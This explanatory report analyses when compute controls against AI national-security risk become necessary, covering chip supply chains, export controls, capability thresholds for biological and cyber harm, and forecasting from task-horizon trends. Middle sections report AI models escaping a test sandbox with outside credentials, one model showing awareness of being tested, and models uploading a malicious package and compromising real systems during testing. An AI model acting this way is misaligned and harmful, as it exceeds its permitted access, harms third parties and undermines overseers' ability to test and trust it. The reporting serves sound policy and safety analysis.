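# Timelines of AI national-security risk and when compute controls become necessary

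## What has to be estimated, and why timing matters

Compute controls are government rules on who may have artificial intelligence (AI) chips, who may use large amounts of computing power, and for what purpose. Governments adopt or consider them because advanced AI may enable states, criminals or AI systems themselves to do enough harm to threaten national security, for example by helping to build biological weapons. Controls take time to write and longer to have an effect, and that effect fades. They also strain trade and diplomacy from the day they start. Anyone who thinks a control may become necessary therefore has to work out when to begin preparing it, which depends on a few dates and durations that nobody knows well.

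### Compute, chips and models

"Compute" is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models. Specialised chips in large data centres supply most of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms (the methods by which a model learns from the data). Analysts count training compute in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. To count chips, they usually take the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, as the standard and convert other chips into H100-equivalents. The research group Epoch AI estimates, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025.

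A developer uses compute to train models and to run them. In training, a model learns from enormous quantities of text, images or other data. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's parameters or "weights", and for the most capable models it uses tens of thousands of chips at once. Running a model, or inference, means using those weights to compute an answer to a question. Running one copy takes far less compute than training the model did, perhaps only a few dozen chips, Sastry and colleagues estimate, but a popular service runs a great many copies. OpenAI, which serves about a billion people, used roughly half of its 2025 compute to run models and the other half for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

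The gap between frontier and open-weight models matters a good deal for security. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at a given time, usually runs on machines its developer owns or rents, so the developer can refuse a customer or withdraw a feature. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once the file is public, its developer cannot recall it, and a regulator cannot realistically find the few dozen chips running it among 20 million. Controls on chips can still limit how many copies an attacker runs at the same time. This gives some protection against harms that grow with the number of copies, but very little if one copy is enough to cause the harm. In that case, a compute control has to work earlier, by preventing or delaying the model's training.

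### Why governments look to chips

Data and algorithms are easy to copy. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and Sastry and colleagues cite this as typical of state attempts to restrict the spread of an idea. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and capacity that one user is occupying is unavailable to anyone else. Whoever holds the chips can also disconnect an unwanted user.

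AI chips are also hard to hide in the quantities that matter. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Outsiders can also count chips, whereas no comparable method exists for counting talent or ideas. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI reconstructs worldwide sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage.

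The strongest reason is probably the supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. AI chips also need specialized fast memory, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) lists only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as suppliers. Further up the chain, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to MacroPolo. A government that can persuade or compel a few companies can therefore affect nearly everyone who wants to train a frontier model.

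This case has gaps, and Sastry and colleagues concede most of them. An owner can hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Finding a data centre does not reveal what its computers are doing. Some dangerous models, particularly narrow ones for biology or military use, may need little compute. Algorithmic progress also reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability, which gradually weakens any control based on an amount of compute.

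### From reporting to monitored sites

The lightest measure is reporting, which lets a government know who is training what but doesn't stop anyone. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required American developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. A cluster exactly at that threshold, running continuously at full speed, would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

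Chip tracking goes a little further. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, and engineers have since worked on ways for a chip to confirm its location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. The purpose is to catch smugglers, who often use shell companies in third countries that relabel the chips and then disappear. A bill to require such tracking was close to passing the US Congress in early December 2026, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

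Most AI developers rent much of their compute, so another measure is to regulate the cloud providers. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A government can require cloud providers to identify their large customers, much as banks must. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, outlines a stronger version that is close to licensing. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider would check for that notice before granting access to the machines.

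Export licensing for chips and chipmaking equipment is the measure with the longest record. The exporter must apply for permission, and the government can ban exports to a given destination by refusing every application. Controls on equipment work more slowly than controls on chips because they affect what a country can manufacture in later years, but not the chips it already owns.

Strict compute controls forbid or cap activity. They include chip bans and caps on training runs, which can be legal limits on FLOP or physical limits. For physical limits, Sastry and colleagues consider chips whose connections to other chips are too slow for very large clusters, and hardware that starts a risky run only when several parties consent. The strictest control is to require that chips be kept in monitored sites. The UN board's brief includes a voluntary version, neutral data centres that rival states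 would build and guard jointly. Nobody has operated either kind of site for frontier AI. For verification built into chips and good enough for use between rival states, the board found expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

Stricter measures usually depend on lighter ones. A government cannot enforce a cap on training runs if it does not know where the large clusters are, so postponing reporting and tracking also postpones any measure that requires them.

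### How compute became a security matter

American officials came to this view through a fairly short chain of evidence. In 2018 OpenAI published *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of the compute behind well-known AI results. It found that this compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase, whereas before then it had doubled about every two years. With more years of data, Sastry and colleagues estimate a doubling time of about six months since 2010. OpenAI's analysts also concluded that governments should get ahead of the trend.

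*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how much language models improve with more compute, which a trend in spending alone does not show. The study trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss fell along a smooth curve as compute rose. When the developer chooses model size and data well, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. The regularity of the curve mattered more than the size of this gain, because it let developers predict the return on a much larger investment before making it. It did not let them predict when a model would acquire a particular skill. Sastry and colleagues note that performance on individual tasks can jump unexpectedly while the loss declines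 smoothly, and this is one reason the date of a dangerous capability is so hard to forecast.

Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI, says in the ChinaTalk interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that the scaling results convinced him between 2018 and 2020 that computing power was the key factor. In the summer of 2020 he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should worry less about data and more about compute. He saw GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released that May, as further confirmation. He and a few like-minded colleagues entered the White House in 2021 and spent that year and the next getting export controls into place, while Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine occupied most of their superiors' attention.

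The United States publicly changed its doctrine in September 2022. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that the country had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department issued export controls that required licences to send advanced AI chips to China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. The controls also restricted chip-making equipment and the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip factories.

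The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives the official reasons as China's military modernisation, the design and testing of nuclear and other weapons, and surveillance. It describes AI as a way to improve these activities and does not mention the possibility that a future model might itself be the danger. Buchanan maintains that the policy was sound without any assumption about very powerful AI, and the stated reasons support his view. Because the best-known compute control was not based on an estimate of when dangerous AI would arrive, its date is weak evidence about when such a control should start.

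It is more useful as evidence of speed. The Bureau cited urgency and skipped the usual public comment period before issuing the rule, and all the restrictions were in force within 14 days, according to its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Preparing the rule had taken well over a year. Even then, Buchanan would have liked to go back and change the technical definition of a restricted chip, which he thinks the government did not get right until 2023.

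Others thought the controls came too soon. Sastry and colleagues attribute to the analyst Paul Scharre the worry that the United States would have done better to keep China dependent on foreign chips for longer. Critics feared that the controls would speed up the development of China's own chip industry. The counterargument was that China had begun building that industry long before 2022. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls. Still, it shows that acting early has drawbacks, so "as soon as possible" is not a satisfactory answer to when controls should begin.

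### The five quantities

A better answer needs estimates of five things.

- The date on which the frontier reaches a dangerous capability, meaning that some frontier model can do the harmful thing for the first time.
- The diffusion lag, the time between a frontier model first having a capability and an open-weight model or a rival having it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance, as CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) recounts.
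- The countermeasure lead time, which runs from deciding to build a defence to having it widely in place. The defence might be a vaccine, or repairs to vulnerable software.
- The control lead time, from deciding on a compute control to its limiting what the target can do. A rule can be law for months before this happens, because the target goes on using the chips it has.
- The control lifetime, the time for which a control keeps a capability out of the target's reach. Smuggling shortens it, and so does algorithmic progress. CNAS, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months, so that after two years a developer would need only an eighth as much.

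An invented example shows how they interact. Suppose that in month 0 a frontier model turns out to be able to guide unskilled people through shutting down a regional power grid. A foreign developer that publishes its weights is 12 months behind. The electricity companies need 30 months to replace their vulnerable equipment. The government can cut off the foreign developer's supply of chips, but it needs 18 months to write the rule, persuade its allies to join and wait for the shortage to affect training.

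If the government starts at month 0, the control takes effect at month 18. The foreign model has been on the internet since month 12, and the control cannot undo its release. To be in time, the government would have to start six months before anyone had seen the capability, relying on a forecast. If testers took three months to notice the capability, a government that waited for their finding would be nine months late.

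Even if the control starts early, it has to keep the capability away from the foreign developer for 18 months, from month 12 until the grid is safe at month 30. If it holds for only ten months, the grid is exposed for the remaining eight.

Small changes in the figures lead to quite different advice. With a diffusion lag of 24 months, the government could wait until it saw the danger and still have six months to spare. If the electricity companies needed only ten months, they would finish before the foreign model appeared, and the case for cutting off the chips would mostly disappear.

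## Deciding which AI capabilities count as a national-security risk

The invented power-grid example began with a clearly defined capability, but forecasters rarely start with one. They can't answer "When will AI be able to make biological weapons?" until someone decides who is making them, with what equipment and help, and how much harm would count. Otherwise, two careful people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree by years about when AI will become dangerous.

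A forecaster first has to choose which actor and which harm to consider. The forecaster also has to list what that actor needs apart from the model, because a model brings the harm closer only if it supplies something the actor lacked. Arguments for compute controls mostly rest on one of four risks: cyberattack, biological or chemical weapons, automated AI research that may end in loss of control, and a military advantage for a rival state.

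### Actors, missing ingredients and evidence

A cyberattack may come from a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service or one person with a grudge. Attacks are carried out mostly through software, so a capable model comes closer to being enough by itself here than for the other risks. The attacker still needs a target with unrepaired flaws, a route to it over a network, and a way to turn access into damage or money. The clearest sign that a model's cyber capabilities had become a national-security risk would be a complete intrusion into a realistic, defended network without a skilled person directing it. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, defines its upper cyber tier in roughly this way, and adds that the model must develop new offensive techniques and adapt to keep its foothold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts that in November 2026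 the company judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be still below that tier. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2 freely. The public version, Fable 5.2, is the same model with stricter safeguards.

A model supplies only part of what a biological or chemical weapon requires. Whether the actor is a terrorist cell, a lone graduate or a state programme, someone still has to obtain materials, do delicate work by hand, produce enough of the agent and deliver it. Known and new weapons need separate forecasts because inventing a weapon takes rare expertise that copying one does not. For known weapons, good evidence of risk would be a supervised trial in which people with little training got further in a laboratory with a model than without one. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment for new weapons, so evaluators set harmless substitute problems and have experts grade the results.

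The actor in automated AI research is at first the laboratory itself, which hands more and more of its research to its own models. Progress could then outrun anyone's ability to check it. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Such a system would need a lot of compute, broad permissions on the laboratory's machines and monitoring weak enough to miss it. A laboratory can try to measure how much its models speed up its research, but evidence about control is harder to interpret. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sealed-off test environment, or sandbox, that it had deliberately weakened, and most had no solution except escape. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1%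 of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. This drop is less reassuring because Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being under test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic accepts makes its behaviour elsewhere harder to predict.

A rival's military advantage does not fit the same scheme very well. The actor is a government, and besides the AI it needs weapons, sensors, data, secure networks and officers willing to rely on the system. The danger depends on the gap between two countries, so no fixed level of capability marks its start. Sullivan's 2022 doctrine of keeping the largest possible lead contains no threshold. A forecaster could instead use an observable event, such as a rival's AI-run system defeating current defences in an exercise, but that evidence would probably arrive too late to be of much use.

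The capability is also an asset to whoever has it. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company complied by switching off both models for every customer. This was the first time the United States applied export controls directly to an AI model, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. Britain's AI Security Institute, a leading tester of such models, lost access. Parts of the US National Security Agency (NSA) also lost access, Defense One reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

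### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

Developers have to decide before each release which safeguards to apply, so some have set written thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Mythos 5.1, a model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on an earlier card, adds that this person might hold an undergraduate science degree, and that the help must extend to deploying a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. The second threshold, "CB-2", covers novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can functionally replace the rare expert talent that Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing them.

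Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 (*System Card*, 22 September 2026). Opus 5.5 performed much like Mythos 5.1 and kept several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. Treating a model as having CB-1 capabilities commits Anthropic to certain safeguards, but does not mean that anyone has watched a novice succeed. For Fable 5.2, these safeguards include automatic filters, called classifiers, that block most biology research requests and pass them to an older model.

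Anthropic reached the same judgement on Mythos 5.2 in November, and the details Mowshowitz quotes from the system card give an idea of how it makes these judgements. Participants had 16 hours with the model to work on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. In the first, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also cited literature that was only loosely relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations.

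Mowshowitz agrees that this falls short of CB-2, but objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what higher number would have changed the answer. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. MCNAIR, which reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, found that most of it depended on the model's failures in exercises run by people. In practice, whether a model meets CB-2 is a panel's opinion about its judgement and originality. An automated test might well be worse, but forecasters cannot extrapolate a panel's opinion as they would a curve.

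### A trial with 153 novices

CB-1 is partly a claim about what people can do in a laboratory. In the largest experiment on that question, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with objectives and a stocked laboratory but no protocols.

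The five tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The main outcome was whether participants completed all three, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

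Some of the other results favoured the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). DNA assembly went badly, partly because the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

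So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a study of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. A real attempt would also be harder than the trial, because participants didn't have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory, or join the steps into one project. But the trial probably understates what AI could do in other ways, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and a determined person would have longer than the trial's eight weeks.

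Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 a month before the trial began. In its *System card* (2025) for the model, the company said it could not rule out this sort of help to weapon makers, so it added safeguards. The trial included Opus 4, and the people who could use it did no better on the main outcome. The precautions can still be justified, because they addressed a different question. A trial assumes no effect and requires strong evidence to reject that assumption. A company about to release a model that might help someone cause mass death has good reason to assume the risk is real until there is evidence of safety. The trial does not provide that evidence, since its pooled estimate puts the probability that AI helps at about 85%.

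The precautions of late 2026 are easier still to defend, because they concern much stronger models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and mention newer biology tools that make fewer errors in sequence analysis, the kind of work on which the novices' models failed. The trial does count against the stronger claim that mid-2025 models could turn novices into competent virologists. A forecaster who had dated CB-1 to 2025 on benchmark scores alone should move that date later. Filters that block most biology research also get in the way of legitimate scientists, so the case for precautions ought to depend on repeating such trials with current models.

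### Senator Warner's statement about classified systems

The best-known claim about AI and cyberattacks came from Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. On 11 June 2026, at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing *AI and the American Dream*, he argued for compulsory testing of frontier models before release. Anthropic's Mythos, he said, "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours." Warner's source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. *The Economist* quoted the remark, and social media users soon turned it into a report that AI had hacked the NSA.

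An American official later gave the Associated Press a milder account, published by KIRO 7 as *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had been testing the government's own systems, and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official added that this did not mean Mythos could exploit them within hours. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, also describes a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers play the attacker, rather than an outside breach. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said an official had told him that Warner misunderstood Rudd. Joshi also thought the quotation should not be taken literally, because the result surely depended on other tools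 and very particular conditions.

Nobody seems to dispute that Mythos quickly found flaws in some very sensitive systems. The NSA has not published the results, so outsiders do not know whether the model entered any of these systems, how many it examined, or how much the human testers contributed. Defense One describes a test of internal networks, and a team that starts inside a network has already passed the barrier that would stop most foreign attackers. Warner's sentence is therefore good evidence that the model finds bugs quickly, but it does little to show that a hostile state could do the same from abroad.

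More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the administration in a letter to lift its order against Anthropic. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks," and many of them used rival and open models for the same work. They wanted Mythos back, which gave them a reason to understate how unusual it was. But if they were right, a forecaster who watches only Anthropic's releases will date the capability's arrival too late.

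Some accidents that summer are better documented. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that this happened in three cases. In one, Mythos 5 mistook its environment for a simulation and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, where the code stole credentials and reached further into the company's infrastructure. In another case, an internal research model that could not reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 others and compromised one company's internet-facing application. These incidents provide better evidence than a benchmark does that models can break into live systems without an expert directing them. They provide little evidence about the kind of well-defended networks Warner had in mind.

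### From a test score to a level of harm

Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the 1,829 previously published software flaws in Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. These scores don't directly measure how much more damage an attacker could do with the newer model. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and David Lindner, a security chief with 25 years in the industry, told Fortune (2026) that it isn't necessarily the most important one. The same skill also helps defenders. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the rate of discovery in scans of Firefox, and that successive rounds of repair had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. A higher score might mean more harm or less, depending on who uses the model first and how quickly repairs reach users.

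An example with invented numbers shows why test scores are only loosely related to risk. Suppose a biological attack requires four independent steps to succeed: planning (30% likely), getting the materials (20%), laboratory work (5%) and delivery (30%). The overall chance of success is 0.09%. A model that raises the chance of successful planning to 90% triples the overall chance to 0.27%. Even perfect planning would raise it only to 0.3%, however high the model's test scores were. A model that raised the chance of successful laboratory work from 5% to 50% would multiply the overall chance by ten, but its score on a written test might barely change.

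Benchmark scores can also understate a change in risk. If a cyberattack has four steps, each with a 30% chance of success, and a new model doubles the chance at each step, the overall chance rises sixteenfold, from 0.8% to 13%. Such a jump is more plausible in cyber than in biology because one model can work on every step, and an attacker can run many copies of it. The expected harm also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does, and benchmarks measure neither.

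Experts are not very good at estimating these figures. Before the novice trial, specialists and practised forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both, and the gap they expected did not appear. Hong and colleagues suggest one reason benchmarks mislead people here. Experts write the questions in technical language, and they can spot a wrong answer or ask a better follow-up question, which novices often cannot do. A model may therefore score very well and still be of limited use to the people CB-1 is about.

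### How the wording moves the date

By late May 2026, Anthropic had changed the definition of CB-2. The earlier wording, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires a model that could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls it a strictly harder threshold to pass. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but placed it below CB-2. A forecaster using the older wording could reasonably have dated the crossing to June, while under the newer wording the crossing had still not happened in November.

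The threshold for automated AI research has been just as sensitive to wording. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic applied two tests: whether the model could substitute for the company's researchers and engineers, and whether AI had dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records an update to this threshold as well as to CB-2. The second test is now whether AI has doubled the pace of development. People still disagree about whether Anthropic has reached that point. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated a speed-up of 1.88 times at Anthropic, with a 95% range of 1.62 to 2.28. The estimate was for a newer internal model than Mythos 5.2, but Mowshowitz considers the two similar enough that Anthropic could not confidently place Mythos 5.2 below the threshold, as it did. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold.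 Its policy applies when the company will "observe or expect" the acceleration, and Anthropic now expected it from future models, which brought the date forward to November 2026.

Analysts who accept the same measurements can easily disagree by years about when AI becomes dangerous. A common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Suppose the time horizon for cyber intrusions is 8 hours today and doubles every six months. One analyst thinks the danger begins when a model can do an expert's week of work (40 hours), and another when it can do an expert's year (2,000 hours). The first expects the danger in about 14 months and the second in about four years, though both might describe their threshold as "a serious cyber operation". If the doubling time were three months, the gap would shrink from 34 months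 to 17, so a vague definition leaves a wider range of possible dates when progress is slow.

A more usable threshold for the power-grid case might be whether a model can cut the supply in at least one of ten attempts on a faithful replica of a regional electricity company's network. The model would be given the company's name and ordinary internet access, but no expert help. The one-in-ten figure is arbitrary, and a government might prefer a different one, particularly if it wants an early warning. But testers could run the exercise on every new frontier model and would know when one had reached the threshold.

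## Forecasting when the leading models reach a dangerous capability

Once a threshold is defined clearly enough to test, forecasters can try to estimate when the leading models will reach it. They usually extend a trend in test results, ask experts, or model how AI speeds up its own development. None of these methods has a long track record. During 2026, forecasters who used them moved some of their dates by a year or more within a few months.

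### Extending a trend

Most trend forecasts start from a model's time horizon. To measure it for hacking, researchers collect tasks of very different lengths, find out how long each takes a human expert, and run the model on all of them. Models usually do worse on longer tasks, so the researchers can fit a curve to the results and read off the time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in AISI's tests.

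If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, its value after t months is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the horizon today and d is the doubling time in months. Rearranged, the formula gives the wait until the horizon reaches some dangerous level H*: t = d × log2(H*/H0). The logarithm is simply the number of doublings still to go.

The Australian group Lyptus Research measured both H0 and d for offensive hacking. It tested models from GPT-2 (2019) to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex (2026) on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Ten security professionals took part in the human side of the study, the group's founder, Sean Peters, writes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. The horizon rose from 30 seconds to roughly three hours, doubling every 9.8 months over the whole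 period and every 5.7 months from 2024 on.

AISI has its own tasks and its own figures. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months, the pace it also gave for some areas in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. (A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers.)

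Suppose models become dangerous when their horizon reaches 160 hours, about a month of an expert's full-time work, and the horizon is three hours in early 2026. The horizon would then have to grow about 53-fold, or 5.7 doublings.

| Doubling time | Source | Wait from 3 to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 months | Lyptus Research, models since 2019 | 56 months |
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 46 months |
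| 5.7 months | Lyptus Research, models since 2024 | 33 months |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 27 months |

AISI's later doubling time puts the threshold in the spring of 2028, and its earlier one puts it around the end of 2029. AISI changed its estimate over one winter, so a forecast based on it would have moved 19 months earlier in the space of three months. The example takes its starting point from one study and its doubling times from another, and AISI's 4.7 months is for 80% reliability. This probably makes little difference, because in November AISI had found the same doubling time at 50% and 80% reliability.

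There is as much reason to doubt the starting value as the slope. Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and testers cap how many a model may use on each task. When Lyptus raised the cap from two million tokens to ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is 1.76 doublings, or about ten months of progress at 5.7 months per doubling, with no change to the model. If the forecast starts at 10.5 hours, the wait at AISI's faster rate falls from 27 months to 18.

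The token cap is therefore partly an assumption about the attacker. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens to compare old models with new ones, and accepts that this understates what recent models can do. In its tests on simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would keep rising beyond that. A lone criminal might stop at a small token budget, but a foreign intelligence service would not, so a forecast about states should start from 100 million.

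Other details of method can change the measured horizon even more. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), a forerunner of the Lyptus study, found a doubling time of about five months but a horizon of only six minutes. Extending that trend to early 2026 gives a horizon of less than 20 minutes, about a tenth of what Lyptus measured then. Some of the difference must be real progress, but the earlier tests also gave each model only one attempt, which *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists among their clear limitations. Two studies with nearly the same doubling time can therefore imply dates more than a year apart.

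A shortage of long tasks makes these problems worse. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and few experts have been timed on those six. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, solved all six on every attempt. AISI's estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is dropped from the data, so the past trend does not depend heavily on any one model. But there is no data between 12 and 160 hours, so a forecaster has to assume that long operations are much like short ones. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction. Anthropic has since released stronger Mythos models, so anyone using the formula at the end of 2026 would need a newer starting value and harder tasks to measure it with.

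The doubling time may not stay constant either. If it is 4.7 months now but each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait in the example shrinks from 27 months to 21, and the horizon becomes infinite after 47 months. If each doubling takes 10% longer, the wait grows to 34 months. Small disagreements about this rate of change lead to very large differences in the forecast when the capability is many doublings away. Thomas Kwa points out in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that, in one well-known forecasting model, changing this rate can move the date at which AI takes over coding from 2028 to 2049.

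### Claude Mythos Preview

AI capability rises in jumps as individual models arrive, which trend lines hide. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was an unusually large jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts about fifteen hacking benchmarks on a common scale and places the model about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Both models also beat AISI's 4.7-month trend by a wide margin.

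A jump of seven months would have ruined the plan in the invented power-grid example, where the government had to start its control six months before the capability's forecast date. If the capability had come seven months early, the government would have started a month after it appeared, and the control would have taken effect seven months after the foreign model was on the internet.

The jump was also hard to see when it happened. Models already scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, so a much better model could gain only a few points. Some testers also had an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. AISI found the difference when it tested a later version on two simulated company networks, where the model starts with access and faces no defenders. In three of ten attempts, that version completed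 the network called Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before.

The jump was mainly in exploit development, turning a known flaw into a working attack. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was as far ahead at finding flaws. The companies that used it found many more flaws than usual, but they were also spending much more on looking. On curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Forecasters should therefore move their predicted date earlier by a larger amount if their threshold depends on writing exploits than if it depends on finding flaws.

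The forecaster then has to decide whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend. If it was a one-off, which an unusually large training run could cause, every later date moves up by about seven months and the old slope applies again. If it began a steeper trend, the dates move up by much more than that. Todd reviewed the evidence in spring 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and found it too early to say which it was. AISI could not tell either.

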